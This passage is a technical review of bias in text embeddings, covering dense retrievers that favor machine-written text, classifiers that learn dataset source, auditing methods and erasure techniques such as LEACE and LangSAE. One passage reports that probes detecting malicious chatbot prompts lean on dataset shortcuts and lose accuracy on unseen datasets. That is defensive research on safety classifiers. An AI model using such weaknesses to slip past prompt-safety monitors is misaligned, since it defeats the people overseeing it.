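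Of the 13 models, the five trained on queries with labelled relevant passages each favored the machine versions on all 14 test sets, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight models differed in which version they favored. Among the general-purpose embedding models, GTE favored machine text on 13 of the sets, while BCE favored human text on 12.

This pattern suggests that the preference comes from training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested this by comparing the same models before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with labelled passages. The table shows how often Contriever's first result was the correct passage in each version.

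| Test set | Training stage | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Before MS MARCO | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| SciFact | After MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| NQ320K | Before MS MARCO | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| NQ320K | After MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |

The preference reversed on both sets. Before training on MS MARCO, another model, E5, strongly favored machine text on SciFact and human text on NQ320K. Afterwards it favored machine text on both, though less strongly on SciFact than before. The training therefore led the models to favor machine text, but did not always strengthen an existing preference for it.

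Huang and colleagues explain this by what contrastive training rewards. For a query q, the ideal score of a text is the logarithm of how much more often the text occurs among right answers than among wrong ones. If p⁺ is a probability among right answers and p⁻ the same among wrong answers, and if we describe a text by its meaning and its surface features, the score becomes

log [p⁺(meaning | q) / p⁻(meaning | q)] + log [p⁺(surface | q, meaning) / p⁻(surface | q, meaning)],

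plus a constant for each query. The second logarithm is zero only if right and wrong answers with the same meaning have the same surface features equally often. Suppose that 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones are fluent. A fluent text then gets log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a clumsy one gets −0.41, whatever the query is about. If language models write more fluently than people, their texts get the bonus more often.

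Labelled answers in MS MARCO are easier for a language model to predict, word by word, than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages are easier to predict than human ones. However, the correlation between this predictability and the search scores is tiny, at most 0.033. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the search models' own encoders and found that it matched relevance barely more often than chance. Other surface features probably account for most of the effect.

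An experiment that changed the wrong answers used in training gives better support for the explanation. Huang and colleagues trained one model using only passages labelled as answers to other queries as its wrong answers, so that right and wrong answers had similar surface features. The model averaged −0.023 on their scale from −1 (only machine text) to 1 (only human text). When they also used wrong answers from the whole collection, which is the usual practice, the average was −0.097. The model with the weaker preference was also worse at finding relevant passages.

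The team also looked for the preference in the embedding space. They subtracted the vector of each human passage from that of its machine version, and the differences tended to point the same way within a test set, across test sets and across models. The benchmark for agreement was low, since it required only a cosine above about 0.11, which is higher than random vectors in 768 dimensions usually have. The average difference also pointed partly along the direction from wrong to right answers in MS MARCO. When the team estimated the human-to-machine direction from other test sets and subtracted each passage's projection onto it, the preference fell by 90% for the model ANCE and 33% for DRAGON, averaged over five sets.

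### Classifiers that learn the source

A classifier can rely on an attribute that predicts the label in its training data but not in later use. Suppose a clinic wants to flag urgent messages, and in its archive every urgent message is a text message and every routine one is an email. Each embedding has two numbers. The first is 0.6 for urgent and −0.6 for routine, and the second is 0.8 for a text message and −0.8 for an email.

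A simple classifier uses the difference between the two groups' average vectors as its direction w. The averages are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), so w is (1.2, 1.6). The classifier flags a message with vector x if w·x is positive.

| Message | In the archive? | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent text message | Yes | 2.00 | Yes |
| Routine email | Yes | −2.00 | No |
| Urgent email | No | −0.56 | No |
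| Routine text message | No | 0.56 | Yes |

Any test on archived messages gives a perfect result, even if the clinic held those messages out of training. Once patients send urgent and routine text messages and urgent and routine emails equally often, half of the decisions are wrong. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because routine text messages score higher than urgent emails.

If every message arrives by email, the classifier flags nothing, but the urgent emails still score higher than the routine ones, so lowering the threshold to −1 would fix this. The problem comes from the archive. If half of the urgent messages and half of the routine ones had been emails, the second number would have cancelled out in both averages, and w would have been (1.2, 0).

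Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a real case of this distortion in classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. Fomin combined 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained a linear classifier on the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-generating model, at the end of each prompt. This state is the vector of one token, not an average over the text, but the classifier works the same way as one trained on pooled embeddings.

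Fomin's classifier for malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUC was 0.912 when Fomin left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested on it. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a dataset's style can reveal the label. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset up to 96.6% of the time.

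The drop averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so datasets with a single label do not fully explain it. Some of the drop may come from new kinds of attack in the unseen datasets rather than from shortcuts. Fomin also tried projecting out the directions that identify the datasets, but this did not close the gap, and those directions partly overlap with the ones that signal an attack.

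A change of domain does not always do so much damage. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) describes a linear classifier (logistic regression) that uses unchanged embeddings to sort statements from accident reports by their role in the accident. On three collections from outside its training domain, its balanced accuracy averaged 76.9%, slightly better than that of a classifier based on weighted word counts. The word-count classifier did slightly better on one of the three.

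Task format can mislead a classifier in the same way as source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the internal states of Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, and it was 100% accurate. But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, with its own vocabulary and question format, and one benchmark offered two possible answers while the others offered four. After the team removed everything that source, number of options and response length could linearly predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

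Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format, but their data can't rule out that it also detected the type of reasoning. Since benchmark and type of reasoning coincide exactly, removing one also removes the other, and the probe would have failed even if the model did represent the type of reasoning. Distinguishing the two explanations would take questions with different kinds of reasoning in the same format.

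### What an audit should measure

An auditor can begin by counting how often a collection's attributes occur together. If all the German texts are court decisions and all the French ones are news, the auditor can't tell whether a probe has detected language or genre. Where the attributes vary separately, the auditor can train a linear and a non-linear probe for each. All versions of a document should be in either the training data or the test data, so that repeated content doesn't inflate the probe's score.

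Probes identify attributes to test further, but they are poor at ranking them by harm. Kiepura and colleagues obtained a linear AUC of at least 0.986 for language or source in the unedited embeddings of all six collections they studied. Two of these collections each contain 8,352 Swiss legal documents in German, French and Italian. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.999 and 1.000, but a search for the same text in another language found it among the first ten results 49% of the time in the first collection and 78% of the time in the second.

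Counting neighbours comes closer to what users see. For each query, the auditor removes the correct results, counts how often each language, script or source occurs among the rest, and divides its share of those remaining results by its share of the pool. A ratio of 1 would mean no crowding. For the Chinese questions in Belebele, the ratio was 9.8 before editing and 4.0 afterwards. In an ordinary collection without translations, a high ratio is only a warning, because Chinese texts may really be more relevant to a Chinese question, such as one about local news.

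Pairs of texts that have the same content but differ in one attribute can show whether that attribute distorts search. Software can create such pairs by converting Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin letters or saving a table in several formats. For each pair, an auditor measures how much the change alters the text's similarity score with a query, then compares that with the correct text's lead over the highest-scoring wrong one. A change of 0.03 can reverse the order if the lead is 0.01, but not if it is 0.2. Averaging the difference vectors, as Bhandari and colleagues did for tables, also helps distinguish a shift that all texts share from one that varies between texts, which needs a different remedy.

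Such pairs often differ in more than the auditor intended. The software library that Bhandari and colleagues used writes JSON column by column by default, so converting a table to JSON also reorders its cells. In Huang and colleagues' pairs, the machine-written passages were often shorter than the human ones. The models trained on labelled passages still favored the machine-written versions after the researchers lengthened them to remove that advantage.

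Small changes in formatting are likely to have mostly small effects. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) measured how strongly an author's name affects the similarity between a query and a document. Changes to capital letters, punctuation, accents or Unicode encoding typically altered this effect by less than 12%. Layout mattered more and was less predictable. Moving the author's name nearer to the start strengthened its effect by 8.4% for an OpenAI model on English text, but weakened it by 6.2% for a Voyage model. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to another. Conversational filler in the query had a larger effect, lowering cosine similarity by 20% to 40%.

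Many search systems pass the first results to a reranker, a model that reads the query and a text together and sorts the list again. This won't necessarily correct the embedding's errors. In *MultiConIR*'s test of query wording, rerankers were less stable than the embedding models. They reversed more than 20% of their preferences, and the worst reversed 34%. The auditor should therefore repeat the neighbour counts and the paired tests on the final list.

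For a classifier, the most informative test is the one Fomin used, leaving out a whole source at a time. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake and genuine news, adds a simple check: train a classifier on the metadata alone, without the text. If it does well, the labels are too easy to guess from how the collection was put together. The audit also separates two reasons why accuracy can fall on new data: the proportion of fake news may have changed, or the classifier may have lost its ability to distinguish fake from genuine. Matching the proportions before comparing the results shows how much of the drop is due to that loss of ability.

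## Removing one labelled attribute

Collections often label every text with its language or source. If an audit finds that one of these attributes distorts search, researchers can use the labels to edit the finished vectors, without retraining the encoder or embedding the texts again. The evidence that this improves search and clustering comes from removing language and source, not script or formatting.

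### Subtracting averages and directions

The simplest method gives every language the same average vector. The software subtracts the average German vector from each German text's vector and the average French vector from each French one, which removes the offset that all texts in a language share. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser proposed in 2019 that this average is the language-specific part of a multilingual encoder's vectors. The method requires a language label for every new text and query. It also removes some meaning if the texts in different languages differ in topic.

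Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias*, introduce language information removal (LIR), which removes directions instead. LIR takes 10,000 sentences in a language, finds the direction that best fits their vectors, and subtracts each vector's projection onto it. Because LIR does not subtract the average first, this direction is close to that of their average vector when the vectors share a large offset. LIR can also remove several directions per language.

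One test of LIR used questions that each have one correct answer in each of 11 languages, with the answers in all languages in a single pool. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100 if all the correct answers rank first.

| How the model was trained | Original | One direction removed | Four removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the same language, languages mixed in a batch | 23.3 | 45.2 | 45.7 |
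| English questions and answers only | 27.8 | 36.7 | 36.4 |
| Question and answer in the same language, one language per batch | 50.8 | 50.6 | 48.9 |
| Question and answer can be in different languages | 62.6 | 59.5 | 56.5 |

LIR nearly doubled the score of the most biased model but lowered the score of the least biased one, because the least biased model's main directions also encode meaning. The table also supports the idea that mixed-language batches train a model to match texts by language. Training on one language per batch worked better than mixing languages and removing the language information afterwards.

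LSAR (Xie et al., 2022) compares the average vectors of many languages, finds the few directions along which they differ most, and removes those directions from every text's vector, so it works on a new text without a language label. INLP (iterative nullspace projection; Ravfogel et al., 2020) trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until the probe does no better than chance. One round is often not enough, because a probe uses a single direction and the groups may differ along others too. But each round removes another dimension, and the procedure doesn't limit the total change.

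### Deriving LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces these rounds with a single formula. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) bases this formula on a proof that linear probes can do no better than guessing if and only if the embeddings have zero covariance with the labels.

Give each group j a label zⱼ that is 1 for its members and 0 for all other texts, and let pⱼ be the group's share of the collection. The covariance between the label and the i-th number of the embeddings is then

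Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = pⱼ × (average of xᵢ in group j − average of xᵢ overall).

This is zero for every number and every group only if all the groups have the same average vector.

If all groups have the same average vector, no linear probe trained with one of the usual losses can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess. The probe gives a text with vector x the score w·x + b, and training looks for the w and b with the smallest loss. The usual losses, including that of logistic regression, are convex, which means that the average loss over several scores is never below the loss at their average. Replacing each text's score with its group's average score therefore cannot raise the total loss. Since the groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, so this replacement gives every text the same score, as a probe that ignores the text could.

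The guarantee applies to the loss, so AUC can still differ from 0.5. Suppose that along some direction 90% of tweets score 1 and 10% score −9, while every bill scores 0. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression on these scores learns a weight of zero. Yet a random tweet scores higher than a random bill 90% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.9.

To achieve zero covariance, LEACE multiplies each vector by a matrix P and adds a constant vector. This also multiplies the cross-covariance by P, so P must map every cross-covariance vector to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which also destroys the embeddings' meaning. LEACE uses the matrix that minimizes the average squared distance between each text's old and new vectors.

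With two groups, let δ be the cross-covariance vector, μ the mean of all embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix. The edited version of an embedding x is x − D(x − μ), where D = I − P and I is the identity matrix. The condition Pδ = 0 then becomes Dδ = δ.

If d is the i-th row of D, the edit changes the i-th number of a text by d·(x − μ), and the average square of that change is dᵀΣd. We want this to be as small as possible while d·δ = δᵢ. Setting the derivative of dᵀΣd − 2λ(d·δ − δᵢ) to zero gives Σd = λδ, so d = λΣ⁻¹δ, and the condition on d·δ then fixes λ at δᵢ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Putting all the rows together gives

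new x = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ.

Each text's embedding moves along the line between the two group averages. The further it seems to lie towards one group, the further it moves. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to numbers in the embedding that vary widely for other reasons.

Suppose that tweets average (1, 1) and bills average (−1, −1), in equal numbers. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently. The first varies widely with topic (a variance of 9), and the second varies little (a variance of 1). Both numbers differ by source, but the second is a much better guide to the source. The LEACE formula subtracts 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ from both numbers, so a tweet at (7, 1) moves to (5.4, −0.6) and keeps most of its first number, which varies with topic. The perpendicular projection from the toy example subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and moves the same tweet to (3, −3). Both edits give tweets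 and bills the same average, but the average squared change is 3.8 for LEACE and 7.0 for the perpendicular projection.

For any number of groups, the formula is

new x = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

The whitening matrix W = Σ^(−½) rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. Q keeps only the directions that covary with the labels after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original vector. Removing the distinction between k groups removes at most k − 1 dimensions, so for three languages LEACE removes at most two of the small multilingual E5 model's 384 dimensions. LEACE needs labels only to compute the formula, and can then edit the embeddings of new texts and queries without them.

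Like subtracting averages, LEACE removes any difference in topic that correlates with the labels. Fan and colleagues point out that this could add errors to the similarity scores as well as remove them.

### Tests on language and source

Fan and colleagues applied LEACE to ten embedding models. They ran the clustering purity test with each model on every pair of the three sources (newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders) and on all three together. Removing source information raised purity in all 40 combinations of model and collection. The largest gain was from 0.332 to 0.524, for MXB-large on executive orders and newspaper articles. On the same two sources, purity for E5-small rose only from 0.289 to 0.290. With all three sources, purity ranged from 0.211 to 0.334 across the models before LEACE and from 0.297 to 0.483 after it.

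To test retrieval, the team used pairs of texts about the same case or event. Each text served as a query, and the only correct result was its partner from the other source or language. The Swiss and US court collections had up to 1,024 pairs each, plus more than 1,500 unpaired texts as wrong answers. The news collection had 444 pairs, each with one article in English and one in Spanish, German or Chinese. The table shows Recall@1, the share of queries for which the partner ranked first.

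| Pair of sources or languages | E5-large | Nomic-v2 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | 0.175 → 0.826 | 0.600 → 0.765 | 0.003 → 0.023 |
| Swiss cases, German and French | 0.300 → 0.852 | 0.596 → 0.767 | 0.008 → 0.030 |
| Swiss cases, French and Italian | 0.831 → 0.983 | 0.968 → 0.979 | 0.040 → 0.260 |
| News, English and other languages | 0.436 → 0.592 | 0.637 → 0.651 | 0.150 → 0.277 |
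| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 0.209 → 0.381 | 0.254 → 0.384 | 0.231 → 0.313 |
| US cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | 0.489 → 0.792 | 0.658 → 0.819 | 0.623 → 0.747 |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Oyez | 0.636 → 0.791 | 0.770 → 0.820 | 0.651 → 0.693 |

LEACE removes only one direction here and adds no knowledge of either language, so E5-large must already have represented German and Italian summaries of the same case similarly, but the language offset hid that similarity. MiniLM, which was built mainly for English, had little such similarity to uncover and still fails on German and Italian after the edit.

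The team fitted LEACE on the same texts it used for testing, which could make the method look better than it is. Kiepura and colleagues avoided this by fitting it on half of the texts and using the other half as queries. With E5-small and the Swiss summaries in three languages, the share of queries with the correct text among the first ten results still rose from 49% to 97%, so the gain does not depend on testing with the texts used for fitting.

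LEACE tends to help more when the attribute dominates the collection. Across the retrieval collections, Fan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the percentage gain in Recall@1 and the share of all variation along the first principal component. This correlation is a useful but rough guide, because percentage gains are large wherever the starting score is low. For example, MiniLM's score for German and Italian rose more than sevenfold, but only to 0.023.

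Fan and colleagues tried deleting only the first principal component on the US cases. This worked for most of the E5 comparisons, but for some other models the results were worse than with no edit. It also sharply lowered scores on unrelated legal searches.

LEACE did not have that drawback. The team fitted it on bills and newspapers, or on LexisNexis and Wikipedia, and applied it to two models on five legal searches, three news searches and eight tests of sentence similarity. Most scores hardly changed. Belebele had one of the larger drops, from 0.312 to 0.303, and the largest gain in the legal searches was from 0.197 to 0.218. Small changes are unsurprising when the edit removes a single direction. The scores show that the edit did little harm to other uses, but not that an eraser fitted on one collection will improve results on another.

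Removing language also helped to match sentences with their translations, though usually only slightly. Fan and colleagues tried it on 28 such tasks with a larger E5 model that was already among the best at them. Scores changed by less than 0.01 on 15 tasks, and none fell by more than 0.01. The largest gain was from 0.283 to 0.500.

### When LEACE does not help

LEACE needs enough texts in each group. Fan and colleagues also tried to remove publisher information from the embeddings of paired English news articles, but retrieval did not improve. The articles came from dozens of sources, many with only a handful of articles each. The method probably failed because the average embedding of five articles reflects their subjects as much as their publisher, so equalizing the averages removes meaning. Equalizing dozens of groups also removes dozens of dimensions. Fan and colleagues suggest merging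 similar sources into broader groups, such as local and national newspapers, before applying LEACE.

Results can also be mixed when the groups are large. Fan and colleagues report that Zhiqi Huang, Puxuan Yu and others found no consistent benefit from LEACE, which they used as a comparison method in a 2024 paper on searching across languages. Fan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. One is that embedding models already do well on the standard benchmarks because they train on similar data. The other is that the benchmarks match short queries to documents, whereas Fan and colleagues' own tests match documents to documents.

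A short query may well have a different language offset from a full document, and an eraser fitted on documents would then correct it badly. But erasure can still help with short queries. LIR improved question answering with two biased models, as did a method that uses a sparse autoencoder.

### Editing with a sparse autoencoder

LangSAE editing, the method with which Kim and colleagues reduced same-language crowding, gives each language its own edit. It has four steps.

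1. **Train the autoencoder.** Its first half turns an embedding of 1,024 numbers into 262,144 feature values, of which it keeps at most the 4,096 largest and sets the rest to zero. Its second half rebuilds the embedding from those. Training minimizes the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt vector, over about 96 million passages in ten languages.
2. **Count activations.** For each language, the team measures the share of texts in which each feature is active, using about 24 million further passages.
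3. **Mask features.** A feature counts as frequent in a language if it is active in at least 99.9% of that language's texts. For a Chinese text, the method sets to zero the features that are frequent only in Chinese, as well as those that are frequent in two or more languages.
4. **Rebuild.** The second half of the autoencoder turns the remaining features back into 1,024 numbers, which the software scales to length 1. Queries and documents both go through this edit.

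A typical text has about 3,450 active features, more than three times the number of dimensions in the original embedding. The vector is therefore sparse only relative to the full set of features, and the method does not reduce a text to a few features that a person could read.

Kim and colleagues compared the edit with two controls. One rebuilds the vectors without masking anything. The other, All-but-the-Top, removes the strongest principal components from all texts, regardless of language. The scores below, for multilingual-e5-large on Belebele, measure how high the correct passages rank in the first 20 results, where 1 is perfect.

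| Language of the questions | Original | All-but-the-Top | Rebuilt only | LangSAE editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.340 | 0.418 | 0.346 | 0.695 |
| Japanese | 0.512 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.712 |
| Arabic | 0.485 | 0.419 | 0.493 | 0.681 |
| Hindi | 0.384 | 0.373 | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| English | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.737 | 0.764 |
| Russian | 0.274 | 0.263 | 0.275 | 0.277 |
| Average of all ten languages | 0.536 | 0.539 | 0.541 | 0.653 |

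Masking accounts for nearly all the gain, since rebuilding alone adds only 0.005 on average. On XQuAD, a similar collection in six languages, the average rose from 0.714 to 0.861, while neither control exceeded 0.720.

The edit barely improved the score for Russian questions on Belebele, but it raised their score on XQuAD from 0.797 to 0.896, so it can work for Russian. A different encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, also did worst on the Russian questions in Belebele, with a score of 0.207. The cause may be something about those questions or passages rather than a language offset that the edit failed to remove.

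LangSAE editing is sensitive to its threshold. The average score on Belebele is 0.653 at a threshold of 99.9%, 0.482 at 99.7% (worse than with no edit), and 0.087 at 99.5%. A slightly lower threshold masks many more features, including some that search depends on. The main results use the threshold that scored best on both benchmarks, and anyone with a different model or collection would have to tune it again.

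It is also unclear what the masked features represent. Masking only the features that are frequent in a single language lowered the Belebele average from 0.536 to 0.518, so the gain depends on also masking features shared by several languages. Kim and colleagues suggest that the shared features may reflect scripts or ways of splitting text into tokens. These features could also be common to nearly all texts and have little to do with any particular language.

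With jina-embeddings-v3, the gains were tiny. The Belebele average rose from 0.540 to 0.543. The XQuAD average rose from 0.741 to 0.756, but rebuilding the embeddings without masking already gave 0.753. As with LIR, the benefit seems to depend on how strongly a model favors texts in the query's language. The experiments don't include LEACE, so they don't show whether a sparse autoencoder does better than a formula that takes seconds to compute. Unlike LEACE, LangSAE editing needs the language of every query and document.

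### What a nonlinear probe still finds

LEACE can leave much of the language information in the embeddings in a form that linear probes miss. Kiepura and colleagues fitted it with the true language labels on half of the Swiss court summaries, then trained new probes on the other half. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.577, but a small neural network reached 0.923. The AUCs were 0.644 and 0.958 for Swiss laws, and 0.615 and 0.880 for the source of US case summaries.

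The linear scores are above 0.5 partly because the probes used new texts. On the texts used for fitting, LEACE reduced the covariance with the labels to less than five millionths of its original size. The averages of another sample will differ slightly, and a probe can detect the difference.

The neural network's much higher scores have another cause. LEACE makes the groups' averages equal, but their vectors can still spread out differently. Suppose German texts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and French texts at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both languages average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. A neural network can still identify every German text by checking whether the first number differs from zero.

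A difference like this can also crowd the top search results with texts in the query's language, even though LEACE guarantees that both languages have the same average similarity to any query. For example, a German query at (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 with half of the German texts, −1 with the other half and 0 with every French text. Both languages average 0, but all the top results are German.

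Whether it happens in practice depends on the collection. In the Swiss court summaries, the correct text was among the first ten results for 97% of queries after the edit, even though the neural network could still detect the language. The correct text came first for 76% of queries, compared with 29% before the edit. Kiepura and colleagues did not test how many of the remaining errors come from language.

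Nonlinear recovery matters more when the purpose is to hide an attribute, such as a person's gender, from any later classifier. Most nonlinear erasers were designed for that purpose.

### Erasing nonlinear information

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that keeps r dimensions and removes the rest. To compare two groups, it uses a closeness measure k(x, y) that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training then minimizes

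average k within group A + average k within group B − 2 × average k between A and B.

This total, taken over all pairs of texts in the full distributions, is zero only when the two groups have the same distribution. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that the method works better after LEACE, which removes the linear part exactly.

They tested this combination on BERT vectors of almost 400,000 online biographies. Before erasure, a neural network could identify the person's gender with 99.4% accuracy. With 150 of the 768 dimensions kept, accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% that comes from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. With only 50 dimensions kept, accuracy was 54.1% for both gender and occupation. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because gender and occupation are related in the data.

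In another test, the label was whether a tweet used African-American or Standard American English, which is partly a matter of style. LEOPARD reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting this label from 88.0% to 57.2%, where guessing gives 50%. To do this, it kept only 15 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting whether the tweet was happy or sad fell from 75.8% to 70.2%.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) is designed to limit this kind of damage by adjusting each text's vector separately. It trains a small neural network to detect the attribute and computes which change to a text's vector would most affect the network's prediction. To avoid producing vectors unlike those of any real text, it keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which the vectors of similar, unedited texts vary. It applies a small step of this change and repeats the process many times,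 retraining the network every eight rounds.

The team tested MANCE on gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and safety, using the internal states of 13 language models. After LEACE alone, a newly trained neural network could still predict the removed attribute, beating a constant guess of the most common label by an average of 19.1 percentage points. Adding MANCE reduced this margin to 1.5 points, while accuracy on a related property that should survive, such as a person's profession, fell by no more than one point. With INLP, adding MANCE reduced the margin from 15.2 points to 1.8. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the team used the test data to choose the best round for each case.

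To test whether staying close to real texts matters, the team allowed steps of similar size in any direction. These steps left 6 to 10 points of detectable information and often damaged the related property too much. In the team's speed test, MANCE took about eight minutes, while LEACE took a few seconds.

Neither LEOPARD nor MANCE reports results for removing language or document source from embeddings used for search. Both methods would need to be tested on texts such as the Swiss court summaries, where search after LEACE already finds most of the correct texts and a further edit could remove meaning along with the remaining language information.

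## Why other attributes remain

Removing language from the embeddings of a mixed collection may still leave court decisions clustered with court decisions and news with news. LEACE makes the average vectors equal only across the groups in its labels, and otherwise changes the vectors as little as possible. It removes a second attribute, such as domain, script or formatting, along with the first only under a strict condition.

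### When one erasure removes two attributes

LEACE erases an attribute C by multiplying every embedding by a matrix P that maps C's cross-covariance vectors to zero. Linear probes lose another attribute, D, only if P also maps D's cross-covariance vectors to zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for two-way labels that P maps a covariance vector to zero only if it lies along C's own, and the argument extends to labels with more groups. LEACE fitted to C therefore also erases D if and only if every cross-covariance vector of D is in the span of C's cross-covariance vectors, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them.

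The span is a single line for a two-way label and at most a plane for three languages. Removing language would also remove domain only if the cross-covariance vector for domain lay exactly in that plane, which is very unlikely in a space of hundreds of dimensions unless the labels are related.

Erasing C with LEACE also removes part of D if D's cross-covariance vector lies close to the span of C's. The whitening matrix rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. If C and D each have two values and θ is the angle between their cross-covariance vectors after whitening, erasing C multiplies the share of D's variance that a linear formula can predict by sin²θ. D keeps 75% of its predictable variance at 60 degrees and all of it at 90 degrees. For two random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the average loss is about 0.1%.

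Real attributes usually overlap more than random directions do. Avitan and colleagues give two reasons: attributes are correlated in the data, and networks represent more attributes than they have dimensions, so some must share directions. They add that whoever erases an attribute usually doesn't know which others are affected.

A cruder eraser removes more of the other attributes, but not selectively. In the *LEACE* experiment on erasing part of speech from BERT's token vectors, the LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions after 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. An edit that large may well weaken domain or formatting, but it also weakens meaning.

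### What correlation leaves behind

Language and domain are often correlated, so erasing one removes part of the other. In the simplest case, without noise, each embedding is

x = aCu + bDv,

where u and v are directions at right angles, a and b are the strengths of the two attributes, and C and D each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is r. The cross-covariance vector of C is then au + brv. It points partly along v, because texts with a high C tend to have a high D.

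LEACE subtracts a multiple of this vector from each text, and without noise that multiple is exactly C. The edited embedding is

aCu + bDv − C(au + brv) = b(D − rC)v.

Everything along u is gone. What remains is proportional to D − rC, the part of D that C doesn't predict. Its covariance with C is r − r = 0, as it should be. Its variance and its covariance with D are both 1 − r², so its correlation with D is

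(1 − r²)/√(1 − r²) = √(1 − r²).

This is 0.87 when r is 0.5, 0.44 when r is 0.9, and 0.14 when r is 0.99. It reaches zero only when one attribute completely determines the other. The result is the same if u and v are not at right angles, provided they don't lie on the same line.

A correlation of 0.44 can still leave the domain, D, easy to detect. Suppose the language, C, is 1 for German and −1 for French, and D is 1 for court decisions and −1 for news. If the two languages are equally common and so are the two domains, a correlation of r = 0.9 between C and D means that 95% of the German texts are court decisions and 95% of the French texts are news.

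| Text | Share of collection | D − rC |
|---|---|---|
| German court decision | 47.5% | 0.1 |
| German news | 2.5% | −1.9 |
| French court decision | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| French news | 47.5% | −0.1 |

All the court decisions have positive values and all the news texts have negative ones, so a probe can still identify the domain of every text. With realistic noise, the probe would often confuse 0.1 with −0.1, and the correlation of 0.44 would be a better guide to its accuracy.

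The edit does not change the distances between German texts, because subtracting rC moves every German text by the same amount. Court decisions and news are still 2 apart. If a search within one language favored texts from the query's domain, erasing language would not fix that.

Language is also readable again among the court decisions alone, where the German ones are at 0.1 and the French ones at 1.9. He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If C and D are correlated, no edit can make the averages for C equal both in the whole collection and within each group of D without also removing everything a linear probe could use to detect D.

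One test of this used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Suppose the hospital wants to share embeddings that help diagnose a collapsed lung without revealing whether a patient has a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one, so someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess who has a tube with an AUC of about 0.89. After LEACE erased tube status, an attacker using only the edited embeddings did worse than that, so the embeddings would pass a common privacy check. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

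Erasing tube status also made the diagnosis harder. Suppose that before the edit, a linear score ranks a collapsed lung above a healthy one 95% of the time, whether or not there are tubes. If the scores are bell-shaped and LEACE changes nothing else about them, a formula from He and colleagues shows that accuracy falls to about 65% for pairs in which only the patient with the collapsed lung has a tube, and rises to 99.8% for pairs in which only the other patient has one. The first kind makes up 39% of all pairs and the second less than 1%, so accuracy falls overall.

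He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalizes the average embeddings with and without chest tubes within each diagnosis, but keeps the overall association between chest tubes and diagnosis. The variant recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE, and chest tubes were about as hard to detect within each diagnosis. For the German and French texts, this would mean equalizing the two languages' average embeddings separately for court decisions and for news, which requires labels for both language and domain.

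*LEACE* found a similar pattern in text, using biographies. Erasing gender from BERT embeddings lowered the accuracy of predicting each person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%, which left profession information almost intact. The paper also compared how often the classifier correctly identified the profession of men and women in the same job. The average gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose again to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the edited vectors. Gender information within professions would explain that rise.

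### When erasing language also erases script

Script meets the span condition exactly if every language in the fitting data has only one script. LEACE uses a separate 0-or-1 label for each language, so the label for a script is the sum of the labels for the languages written in it. The Cyrillic label, for example, might be the Russian label plus the Ukrainian one. The script label's cross-covariance vector is then the sum of the language labels' vectors, so erasing language also erases script, at least for linear probes. After erasure, all languages have the same average vector, so any group of whole languages has that average too.

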